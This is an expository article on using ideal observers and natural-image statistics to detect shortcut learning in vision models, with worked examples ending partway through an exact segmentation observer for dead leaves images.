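# Detecting shortcut learning in vision models with ideal observers built from natural-image statistics

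## Shortcuts, ideal observers and the statistics of natural images

A vision model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of an object or the distance to a surface. Engineers train the model on a large collection of images with known answers, then score it on images it has not seen. A high score shows that the model has learned a rule that works, but not what the rule is. Shortcut learning occurs when the rule depends on peculiarities of the image collection and fails when the images change.

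The ideal observer comes from the study of human and animal perception. It is a mathematical model that performs a visual task as well as possible, given the information in the image and how often each kind of scene occurs. Vision scientists have compared people with ideal observers for decades. Making the same comparison with a trained vision model might reveal whether it relies on scene structure (the surfaces, objects, depths and occlusions in the world that produced the image) or on something incidental to its training set. Deriving an ideal observer requires knowing how images of the world are distributed, which is the subject of natural-image statistics.

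### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut. A decision rule is any way of getting from an image to an answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, where the rule the model's designers intended would still work.

In their toy example, they trained a small, fully connected three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted category, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

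The ordinary test missed this because more than one rule gives the right answer on its images. Geirhos and colleagues point out at least three: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). Machine-learning researchers commonly shuffle one pool of images and split it into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same distribution. Such test data are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Two rules that give the same answer on every image the pool can supply will earn the same score, however large the test set is. Telling them apart requires images from a different distribution. For example, the pixel-counting rule fails when the size of the shapes is randomised, and the position rule fails when their position is. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by members of the same team, adds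 that position and shape are equally valid solutions given the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than position.

A shortcut is one of four kinds of decision rule, which differ in which images they work on. The first kind fails even on the training images. In a task of telling stars from moons, for example, a rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails because moons contain white pixels too. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on images from other sources. The intended rule works on all three.

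Which shortcuts a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" rule in the definition is subjective, and that for complex problems nobody can write it down. Much of the appeal of ideal observers is that the best rule follows mathematically once someone has stated the task and the distribution of images, regardless of anyone's intuitions about which rule was intended.

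### Ideal observers

An ideal observer is a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task optimally given the available information (Geisler, 2010, *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research*). *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) explains how to construct one.

To build an ideal observer, the researcher first defines the task by listing the possible states of the world ω, the images s the observer may receive, and the responses r it may give. A state might be that a target is present or absent, or that one surface lies a certain number of centimetres behind another. The researcher also assigns a loss C(r, ω) to giving response r when the true state is ω.

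Next comes the posterior, the probability of each state once the image is in. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(ω | s) = p(s | ω) × p(ω) / p(s)

Here p(ω) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone has seen the image. The likelihood, p(s | ω), is the probability that the state would produce this image. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The observer then picks the response with the lowest expected cost:

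r_opt(s) = the r that minimises Σ C(r, ω) × p(ω | s), summed over all ω

(Geisler and colleagues write this with utilities and maximise, which comes to the same thing.) If all errors are equally bad, the formula reduces to choosing the most probable state. With only two categories, a and b, the observer should answer b whenever

p(s | b) / p(s | a) > p(a) / p(b)

The left side is the likelihood ratio and the right side is the prior odds. If the categories are equally common, the ideal observer chooses b when the ratio exceeds 1. If a is 44 times as common as b, the ratio must exceed 44. For a quantity such as depth, the estimate that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the posterior.

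An ideal observer still makes errors. Geisler and colleagues describe a task in which the observer sees two short pieces of contour at the edges of an occluding surface and has to decide whether they belong to the same physical contour. Measurements of natural images show which directions and relative orientations are typical of pairs from the same contour and of pairs from different contours. The two groups overlap, so even the best rule misclassifies some pairs. The ideal observer is right 87% of the time. The remaining 13% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution. People who saw the same stimuli were right 83% of the time, close to the ideal observer's accuracy.

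An observer is ideal only for a particular task, distribution and set of available information, and changing any of them produces a different ideal observer. For example, the best response to a doubtful image changes if false alarms become more serious or if targets become rarer, which lowers their prior probability.

The information given to an ideal observer matters just as much, as a second experiment in the same chapter shows. People estimated the grey level of a missing pixel in a natural photograph. Their mean squared error was about 246, compared with about 90 for a near-optimal observer that used the luminance of neighbouring pixels. But the retina probably passes on something closer to contrast, meaning luminance relative to the local average. When the researchers trained the observer on contrast images instead, the same human answers matched its performance. Researchers can also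 deliberately restrict the information, for example to colour alone, to get an observer that is ideal only within that restriction.

The most natural ideal observer to compare with a neural network is one that starts from pixels, as the network does. *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* (2020) calls these observers "image-computable". An observer that receives hand-measured angles between contours is easier to derive, but it skips the step of finding the contours.

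### d′ and efficiency

Percentage correct is an awkward measure of how well an observer tells two things apart, because it also depends on how readily the observer says yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every image produces a single number inside the observer, the decision variable, and that the observer answers "present" when this number exceeds some criterion. Over many images without the target the numbers form one distribution, and over many images with it they form another. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two means in units of the standard deviation:

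d′ = (mean with target − mean without target) / standard deviation

Nobody needs to look inside the observer to find it. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of target images that get a "present", the false-alarm rate is the share of empty images that get one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve.

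Efficiency compares an observer with the ideal one:

efficiency = (d′ of the observer / d′ of the ideal observer)²

Suppose that half of the images contain a target and that the ideal observer reaches a d′ of 2, which gives 84% accuracy with the best criterion. A model answers "present" on 69% of the target images and 31% of the empty ones. The z-values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so its d′ is 1 and its accuracy is 69%, 15 percentage points below the ideal observer's. Its efficiency is (1/2)² = 0.25, a quarter of the ideal observer's.

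Because efficiency is a square, its reciprocal for a fixed target in Gaussian noise is the factor by which the noise variance must increase to reduce the ideal observer's performance to the real observer's. In the example, this factor is 4. Geisler and colleagues calculate an analogous factor of 1.5 for people in the contour task. The factor is typically above 10 for people detecting targets on fixed backgrounds, where only photon noise limits the ideal observer.

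### What natural images have in common

All of this requires the probabilities in Bayes' rule, which nobody knows in full for photographs of the world. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considers a patch of only 4 × 4 pixels with 16 grey levels. There are 16¹⁶ such patches, more than ten billion billion, and one would have to see many times that number to learn how often each occurs. Researchers measure summary regularities instead.

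The best-known statistical regularity of natural images concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequency) to fine detail (high frequency). In natural images, the amplitude of these waves falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so doubling any frequency roughly halves the amplitude. Power is amplitude squared, so it falls roughly as 1/f². Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, report that estimates of the power exponent are typically near 2.

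A curve of this form has no preferred size, which is one sign of scale invariance. Ruderman describes this as the statistics of a large set of pictures staying the same whatever the focal length of the camera lens. This is plausibly because objects can be at any distance, and so can appear at any size. The pattern is robust even though, as *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) notes, researchers use "natural" loosely, for indoor scenes and vehicles as well as trees.

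However, the spectrum captures rather little of the structure of a natural image. Simoncelli and Olshausen show this with two images. One is random noise with a natural spectrum, and it contains no edges or contours. The other is a photograph whose spectrum they have flattened, and its lines and edges are still easy to see. Much of the structure that the spectrum misses comes from occlusion. A near object hides what is behind it rather than adding its light to it, which creates a sharp border. The dead leaves model reproduces this property by generating synthetic images in which randomly placed opaque shapes cover one another until the image is full.

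The 1/f spectrum probably comes from the distribution of object sizes rather than from occlusion. According to the calculations in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), opaque shapes of a single size give an oscillating spectrum that follows no power law, while transparent shapes can give a power law if their sizes vary in the right way. Synthetic images can therefore have a natural spectrum without natural edges, or the reverse.

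Tasks about the scene also need joint statistics, which link image features to properties of the world. Estimating these requires measurements of the world as well as photographs. Adams, Elder and colleagues (2016), in *The Southampton-York Natural Scenes (SYNS) dataset*, surveyed random locations in 25 categories of indoor and outdoor scene with a laser range scanner, a panoramic camera and stereo photography. Using similar data, *Natural scene statistics predict how humans pool information across space* shows that surface orientations at nearby points in an image are correlated, because natural scenes consist mostly of continuous surfaces with relatively few breaks between them.

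Brightness also carries some information about depth, because darker points within a small region of an image tend to be farther away. Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information*. Under diffuse light, such as that from an overcast sky, a point inside a crevice receives less light than a point on a ridge because it is exposed to less of the sky, and it is usually also farther away. The cue is unreliable, since a dark patch may just be dark paint, but an ideal observer would still use it with a modest weight.

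### Regularities of the world and regularities of a dataset

Crevices are dark because of how light travels, whereas a dataset regularity is a statistical link between image features and labels that holds in a particular collection of images and need not hold elsewhere. For example, Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

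Large, varied image collections also have such fingerprints. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which of three large collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. They were right on 84.7% of pictures they had not trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports 82.0% for a smaller-scale version, with a million training images per collection, and examines which image properties reveal the collection. Every image is transformed, for example into a depth map that keeps the geometry and discards the texture, and a new network is trained on the result. Any remaining accuracy above chance must come from information that the transformation kept.

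This kind of test has become popular. *What Are We Really Measuring* (2026) lists applications to licence plates, emotion recognition and brain scans. Such a test shows that the regularities exist and that a network can find them when trained to, but not whether a network trained for a different task, such as naming objects, relies on them.

Grass behind cows is harder to classify than the hospital token, because the link is partly natural and partly a product of the dataset. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows a recognition system that labels cows correctly on alpine pasture and misses or misclassifies them on a beach, in waves or on a boat. Cows graze, so they often do appear on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues say that many opportunities for shortcuts follow from natural relationships. But the strength of the link in a dataset depends on who took the photographs and where. Ruderman,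 who photographed a New Jersey wood in springtime, remarks that there is no "right" set of natural images, because each environment has its own statistics.

Suppose half the photographs in a collection contain a cow, and grass appears in 90% of the cow pictures and 20% of the others. An ideal observer that sees only whether there is grass should put the probability of a cow at 82% when there is grass and 11% when there is not. Using the grass is correct for this collection. In a second collection, where grass is equally common with and without cows, the same observer should ignore it.

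Suppose the first observer is shown a whole picture of a cow on a beach. The missing grass counts against a cow by 8 to 1, but a clear view of the animal should count in favour by far more, assuming that cows look much the same on sand. The ideal observer therefore still classifies the image as a cow, even though beaches were rare in its collection. It would make mistakes mainly when the animal is tiny, blurred or half hidden. People behave somewhat similarly. They recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, but their accuracy suffers much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. So a system that fails on a cow in plain view is either giving the background too much weight or extracting too little information from the animal, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

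## What a comparison with an ideal observer can and cannot prove

The simplest argument for comparing a vision model with an ideal observer goes like this:

1. Researchers can compute the ideal observer's accuracy on a task.
2. A model that comes close to this accuracy uses the same information as the ideal observer.
3. The ideal observer uses scene structure.
4. Therefore, a model close to the ideal relies on scene structure, and a model far below it relies on a shortcut.

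The argument fails as it stands. All three premises are doubtful, and the claim that the ideal observer uses scene structure is often false.

### The ideal observer takes the shortcut too

An ideal observer uses everything that predicts the label, so the ideal observer for the pneumonia scans would use the hospital's metal token. Matching its performance is therefore no evidence that a model relies on the lungs rather than the token. A model that used only the lungs would perform worse than the ideal observer, so the comparison would wrongly count against it.

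This follows from what a shortcut is. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about software that chooses between algorithms, gives a formal definition that applies equally well to images. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks:

p(answer | core, spurious) ≠ p(answer | core)

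The two sides are equal once the system is in use, so any observer that is ideal for the training distribution must use the spurious part.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) accept that some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal. They therefore define "shortcut bias" as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance. A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the training data justify.

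The objection matters only when structure leaves some doubt about the answer, as it usually does in tasks like judging depth from one photograph. When structure settles the answer completely, as with the cow in plain view, the ideal observer for the training images is also ideal for images in which the shortcut has changed, so a network that fails on those images has departed from the ideal. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that structure settles the answer completely in many standard test problems for shortcuts.

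Building the observer from the statistics of the natural world instead of those of the dataset helps only with shortcuts that the dataset created. In the examples from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), such an observer would ignore a signature that appears mostly on pictures of one kind of bird, but would still expect waterbirds near water.

### Several observers instead of one

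The reply to the main objection is to compute more than one observer. The full observer may use everything in the training distribution. A structure-only observer may use only cues that come from the surfaces, objects, depths and occlusions in the scene, and a shortcut-only observer may use only the suspected shortcut. (Restrictions can also apply to the parts of Bayes' rule, which gives observers that know only the prior or only the likelihood.)

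In *2D Observers for Human 3D Object Recognition*, Liu and Kersten call such devices "constrained ideal observers" and explain that they are useful because each is the best of its class. A real observer that outperforms a constrained ideal must have used something unavailable to the ideal. That result also rules out every other model under the same constraint.

A shortcut-only observer can be easy to derive. Suppose a shortcut feature, coded +1 or −1, agrees with the correct label on a fraction λ of the training images. *Complexity Matters* (2024) proves that the best output for a model that receives only this feature is the feature's value multiplied by log(λ / (1 − λ)). This output assigns probability λ to the label that the feature indicates. The structure-only observer is usually much harder to derive.

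Researchers also have to suspect a shortcut before they can build an observer for it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show how this can go wrong in a language task, judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or neither. Researchers often check such a dataset by training a new network on the hypotheses alone. If the network does well, the dataset is flawed, because the task should require the premise. But a poor score doesn't rule out a flaw. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together gave away the label but neither did alone. A network that sees both sentences can get every answer from the code, but the check misses this because its network sees only one.

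A milder case occurs in real data for natural language inference. A network given only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of examples, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although a person would find that noun useless. By analogy, the colour of an image's border and the position of a watermark might each be uninformative but together reveal the label, and an observer restricted to either one would miss this shortcut.

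### Two cues, worked through

A small example shows what the observers can establish. Images fall equally often into categories A and B, and each image provides two numbers, one from scene structure and one from a shortcut. Within a category, the two numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The structure cue averages +0.5 in category A and −0.5 in category B, so its d′ is 1. The shortcut cue averages +1 and −1, so its d′ is 2. Hermann and colleagues use essentially this set-up, but with correlated cues.

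For cues like these, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the cue's value multiplied by its d′. Independent evidence adds up, so the full observer computes

structure + 2 × shortcut

and answers A when the total is positive. Its d′ is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. With equally common categories, accuracy is the area under the normal curve below d′/2.

Now suppose the link reverses at test, so that the shortcut cue averages −1 in category A and +1 in category B. The observers keep the rules that were ideal in training. In category A, the full observer's total averages 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and still has a standard deviation of 2.24, so it is positive only 25% of the time.

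| Observer | d′ in training | Accuracy before the reversal | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Shortcut only | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Both cues | 2.24 | 87% | 25% |

The shortcut-only observer's accuracy is within three percentage points of the full observer's, even though it uses no structure. Its efficiency is 2² / 2.24² = 80%, while the structure-only observer's is 20%. The structure-only observer therefore looks far worse when measured against the full ideal, even though it doesn't rely on the shortcut.

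A model with 80% accuracy before the reversal must be using the shortcut, because no rule that uses only structure can exceed 69%. But we can't determine from that accuracy how much the model relies on the shortcut. A model that adds the two cues without noise needs to give the shortcut a weight of only about 0.41 to reach 80%, far below the ideal weight of 2, and would get 53% after the reversal. A model that used only the shortcut, with some noise, could also reach 80% but would fall to 20% after the reversal.

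A model that scores 69% is more ambiguous. It could be using structure ideally, or using the shortcut with enough internal noise to reduce its d′ from 2 to 1. Either model would score 69% in training and on any i.i.d. test. Of the accuracy scores in this example, only the one after the reversal distinguishes them, because the model using structure stays at 69% while the one using the shortcut drops to 31%.

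Adapting a rule for interpreting animal behaviour, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers should by default not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would adequately explain its performance. This is sensible advice about the burden of proof, but following it doesn't reveal which of the two models they have.

### Accuracy above the structure-only bound

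The inference from 80% accuracy has a precedent in experiments on people. Liu and Kersten taught three people what three-dimensional wire-frame and ball-shaped objects look like from 11 viewpoints each. The participants then saw two distorted copies of an object, from either a learned viewpoint or a new one, and chose the copy that was more like the original. The researchers compared the participants with constrained ideal observers that stored the learned views as separate flat pictures. The most flexible of these observers could rotate, stretch and shear the pictures in any way, but it couldn't combine them into a solid object.

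People's efficiency relative to these observers was higher for new viewpoints than for learned ones, and in several cases it exceeded 100%. The exception was a set of flat, V-shaped objects, for which stretching and shearing a picture reproduces the effect of rotation exactly. Liu and Kersten concluded that people had used some three-dimensional information. *Object classification for human and ideal observers* (Liu, Knill and Kersten, 1995) reports an earlier experiment of this kind. People's efficiency was at most about 20% relative to an observer that used all the information in the images, but over 100% relative to the best observer restricted to flat views, and only the second comparison revealed what kind of information people used.

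A vision model that beats an ideal observer limited to one cue must be using something other than that cue. In the two-cue example, a model at 86% beats both the structure-only observer and the shortcut-only observer, so it uses both cues.

The comparison depends on the bound being right. If structural cues allow at most 82% accuracy but a researcher puts the limit at 69%, a model that reaches 80% without shortcuts will appear to use them. A researcher can easily set the bound too low by leaving out a legitimate cue. The people in Liu and Kersten's experiment could see shading and occlusion, which the constrained ideal observers did not use, so an efficiency above 100% did not by itself prove much. Liu and Kersten argued that the extra cues were about equally useful for learned and new viewpoints, and based their conclusion on the difference between the two. Another easy mistake is to use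 an observer that isn't the best of its class. A network trained on structural cues alone may fall short of the accuracy those cues allow, so its accuracy is only a minimum for the bound. Estimates of Bayes error are therefore especially important when nobody can derive the ideal observer.

Liu and Kersten also chose the settings that made their flat-view observers perform best on new viewpoints. This made people's advantage there as small as possible, and so made their own conclusion harder to reach. Anyone who claims that a model takes shortcuts should likewise choose the settings that make the structure-only observer perform best.

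### Errors that follow the shortcut

A model's individual errors contain much more information than its accuracy, which reduces thousands of answers to one number. A model that relies on a shortcut should make errors on images where the shortcut is misleading. For example, a model that uses grass to recognize cows should fail on a cow without grass.

Researchers often measure this with error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing networks with people. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

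κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 for agreement at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of deliberately distorted test images, gave values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people.

In the two-cue example, error consistency can separate the two 69% models without any reversal. The model that uses structure ideally has a κ of 1 with the structure-only observer and 0 with the shortcut-only observer. The model that uses the shortcut noisily has a κ of 0 with the structure-only observer but only about 0.26 with the shortcut-only observer, because it agrees with that observer on 73% of the images and chance would give 63%. A model that uses only the shortcut can therefore have a low κ with the shortcut-only observer if it uses the shortcut noisily.

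Noise has less effect on a measure that uses the decision variable behind each answer. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) find the direction in the activity of a network layer, or of a set of recorded neurons, that best separates two categories of object. Each image's position along this direction is its decision variable. They correlate two observers' decision variables across images of the same category. To correct for noise, they split each network's units, or each animal's neurons, into halves and divide the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer.

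Measuring the correlation between observers is useful because two pairs of observers can have the same accuracy but very different correlations. In one study, the correlation between two macaque monkeys was about 0.57, while 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys. More accurate networks had lower correlations. This shows that the networks and the monkeys separate the categories differently, but monkeys aren't ideal observers and the result doesn't identify the networks' cues. Researchers could apply the same method with a shortcut-only observer in place of the monkeys if they can compute its decision variable for every image.

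A model's errors count as evidence that it uses the shortcut only if several assumptions hold. The structure-only and shortcut-only observers must disagree on enough images, which they won't if grass and clear views of cows nearly always occur together. Some images, such as dark photographs, may also be hard for both observers and the model, so their errors will agree even if the model never uses the shortcut. A safer test is whether the model follows the shortcut-only observer on images where the structure-only observer gives a different answer. There may be few such images, and κ is already imprecise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that the usual estimate of κ is biased, and focuses on measuring its uncertainty.

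Hermann and colleagues avoided most of these problems by generating their own inputs. After training each network, they tested it on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two cues, in which the cues agreed as often as they disagreed. They measured the network's reliance on the shortcut as the difference between how closely its answers followed a rule based on the shortcut alone and how closely they followed a rule based on the core cue alone. They measured the optimal classifier's reliance in the same way.

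The networks often relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. Their reliance depended on how easy the cue was to extract as well as how well it predicted the label. In one version, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network (ResNet-18) favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was the poorer predictor. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to introduce it. This is about the cleanest use of an ideal observer to detect a shortcut, because the network can be shown to rely on the shortcut more than is optimal. The optimal classifier was known exactly because the researchers had designed both cues themselves.

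### Cue weights that don't change

Blur the background of a photograph, and a good observer will pay less attention to it. For estimating a quantity such as depth from several cues, the ideal weight of each cue has a simple formula, given for instance in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026):

weight of cue i = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ (1/σⱼ²)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error that cue i would give on its own, and the sum runs over all the cues. The formula assumes that the cues' errors are independent. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) describes weighted averaging as a special case that also requires Gaussian distributions. For cues that don't meet these conditions, the ideal observer may follow a different rule, so a model's departure from the formula may not be an error.

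In the two-cue example, suppose the shortcut becomes noisier, and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 while its d′ falls from 2 to 0.5. The ideal weight on the shortcut falls from 2 to 0.125, which gives 71% accuracy. An observer that keeps the old weight gets 62%, which is worse than if it had ignored the shortcut. If a model doesn't reduce its weight on the shortcut, that suggests it applies a fixed rule instead of weighting the cue by how reliable it currently is.

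Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian inference can combine cues almost optimally in a single situation. Near-ideal performance is therefore only weak evidence that an observer is Bayesian, although the claim requires it. Their result also weakens the premise that a model that performs near the ideal must work as the ideal does. They prefer to test whether the observer copes immediately with a familiar task in a new environment, or with a new task in a familiar one. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, point out that near-ideal performance can still rule out many processes that are too wasteful to achieve it.

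An ideal observer can adjust to a change only if it has information about it. Blur is visible in the image, so an observer that has learned what blur does can reduce the weight at once, but a reversed label isn't visible. In the example, the full observer got 25% after the reversal because it kept using the rule that was ideal in training, and nothing in the images indicated that the rule no longer held. An observer with information about the reversal would subtract the shortcut and return to 87%. The reversal therefore shows that a model relies on the shortcut, but not that it relies on it too much. To test for excessive reliance, a researcher has to use a visible change, or give the model some newly labelled images and see whether it adapts.

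Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four models that take both text and images. Each question came with a passage that supported one answer and a picture that supported another. The researchers blurred the picture to varying degrees and replaced varying numbers of words in the passage. They also measured how strongly each source moved the model's answer on its own. Their account of the combined answer is

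preference = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior preference

where preferences and evidence are logarithms of odds, and β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to text and images. They fitted the two weights on cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the cases in which both were. The formula explained between 80% and 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that simply followed the more confident source did much worse, at 45% to 61%.

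Barua and colleagues usefully separate the weight a model gives each source from the strength of the evidence that source provides. Earlier work had accused such models of blind faith in text, but the study finds that a model can side with the text even while giving image evidence more weight, because the text is the stronger evidence. A vision model that relies on grass could likewise be weighting it correctly. However, the study measures evidence from the model's own responses to each source, not from the information in the image. If a model extracts too little from the image, the test will count the image as weak evidence and detect no error in the weights.

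The same limit applies to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), which calculates ideal weights from the errors each model makes when given one cue at a time. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Wrong weights may also reflect the order in which a model learned the cues. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks rely less on simple cues if those cues were less reliable early in training.

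### Why models fall short of the ideal

A model that performs far below the ideal isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut, because nearly everything falls below the ideal, including people. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) start from the finding that human efficiency at recognising objects was under 10%, and test explanations such as poor use of fine detail. For deep networks classifying objects in noise, *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* gives an efficiency of about 0.00007. A gap that large shows that the networks waste most of the information, but it doesn't show how they waste it.

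Noise is one explanation, as the second 69% model showed. Another is a poor way of choosing an answer. An observer might calculate the correct posterior probabilities but then pick each answer with a frequency equal to its probability, instead of always picking the most probable one. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calculates that this alone reduces an otherwise ideal observer's efficiency to around 50% when it is right 75% of the time. Such an observer has made perfect use of the image and taken no shortcut. Too little training also lowers efficiency, because a network that has seen few examples can't estimate the right weights accurately.

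A model can score below the ideal observer because its architecture makes a shortcut hard to use. The ideal observer for the star and moon pictures could classify every picture correctly by position, but a convolutional network can't easily do that. If some of the shapes were too blurred to recognise, the network would score below the ideal observer because it relied on shape.

A researcher can add limitations to the ideal observer one at a time, which Conrey and Gold (2009) call sequential ideal observer analysis. The researcher might first give it the network's input resolution, then an estimate of the network's internal noise, and recalculate the observer's accuracy after each step. If these limits account for the whole gap between the observer's accuracy and the network's, a shortcut isn't needed to explain it, though one could still be present. If a gap remains, a shortcut is one of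 several possible explanations, and the researcher still has to test for it with restricted observers or altered images.

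## An exact ideal observer for synthetic images of overlapping objects

Ideal observers are easier to derive for synthetic images than for photographs, because the person who writes the image-generating program also sets the probabilities. The program has to be simple enough to analyse mathematically but still produce images with some scene structure. The dead leaves model, which fills an image with overlapping opaque shapes, is probably the best candidate. Researchers can calculate its ideal observer exactly, and from the pixels alone, for one task, deciding which pixels belong to the same object. They can also calculate two simpler observers, one that ignores geometry and one that ignores colour.

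### The dead leaves model

Georges Matheron usually gets the credit for the model, which he described in 1968. Its images look like fallen leaves on a forest floor. Several variants exist. The one in *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025), by researchers in Darmstadt, generates an image as follows:

1. Draw the radius r of a circular leaf from a density proportional to r⁻³, between a smallest and a largest radius.
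2. Draw the position of its centre uniformly from the image and a margin around it, so that leaves can reach in from outside.
3. Give the leaf every pixel it covers that doesn't already belong to an earlier leaf.
4. Repeat until every pixel belongs to a leaf.
5. Draw one colour for each leaf, then add random noise to each pixel separately. The noise stands in for texture.

The first leaf is nearest to the viewer, and each later leaf lies behind all earlier ones. The program can stop once the image is full because any further leaf would be hidden. The Darmstadt researchers generated their test images with a Python package that Mahncke, Wallis and Schmittwilken (2026) describe in *deadleaves*.

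The density r⁻³ makes the images look similar at every scale. Leaves with a radius between 5 and 10 pixels are four times as common as leaves between 10 and 20, but their average area is a quarter as large, so the two groups have the same total area. Without limits on the radius, the image would consist of a single leaf or of a separate leaf for every pixel.

Dead leaves images share several statistics with photographs, including the power spectrum. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (Pitkow, 2010) explains some of the others. A simple edge detector subtracts the brightness on one side of a small region from the brightness on the other. In photographs, most of its responses are close to zero, but large responses are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. Its responses to dead leaves images have the same heavy tails. In both kinds of image, when one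 detector responds strongly, its neighbour's response becomes more variable, although its average doesn't change. Pitkow's explanation is that object borders are long, so a border that crosses one detector often crosses the next, and the sign of the second response depends on exactly where it crosses. Gaussian noise with a natural spectrum doesn't produce heavy tails, because any weighted sum of Gaussian pixels is itself Gaussian.

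Dead leaves images match photographs only in part. Dividing a photograph's brightness by its local standard deviation gives a roughly normal distribution, but doing the same to a dead leaves image does not. The heavy tails also depend on each pixel averaging the light over a small area, as a camera's pixels do. When Pitkow instead treated each pixel as a single point, as the exact observer does, the responses formed a narrow peak with a broad tail, which doesn't fit photographs closely.

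### The prior comes from geometry

The task is segmentation. The observer receives the values s of a set of pixels and has to divide the pixels into groups, one for each visible leaf. Such a division is a partition, m. By Bayes' rule,

p(m | s) ∝ p(s | m) × p(m)

and the ideal observer picks the partition for which this product is largest. Pitkow derived both factors in order to study image statistics. The Darmstadt researchers turned his results into an explicit segmentation observer, and they are clear that the core mathematics is his.

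The prior p(m) is the harder factor. Consider the nearest leaf. It may miss all the pixels, in which case it has no effect and the next leaf takes its place. It may cover exactly one of the groups in m. Or it may cover some other set of pixels, which makes m impossible. If it covers one of the groups, leaves further back must divide up the remaining pixels, and those leaves form another dead leaves image with the same statistics. The same argument therefore applies again to the smaller set, until no pixels remain. For groups v₁, v₂, … listed from front to back, this gives

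p(m) = Π p(leaf covers exactly vᵢ) / p(leaf covers at least one pixel)

where each factor considers only the pixels that the leaves in front have left uncovered.

The Darmstadt researchers work through an example with a 3 × 3 grid of pixels and leaves whose radius is between one and two pixel spacings. The front leaf covers the four pixels at the top right. The second covers the left column and the middle pixel of the bottom row, and the third covers the remaining corner. Leaving out constants that cancel, they get

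p(m) = (0.418 / 15.156) × (0.321 / 11.918) × (4.355 / 4.355) ≈ 0.00074

The last factor is 1 because any leaf that covers at least one remaining pixel must cover the only one left.

This is the probability for one depth order. The task doesn't require identifying which leaf is in front, so the observer has to add up the probabilities for all possible orders. With three leaves there are six orders, and with nine there are 362,880.

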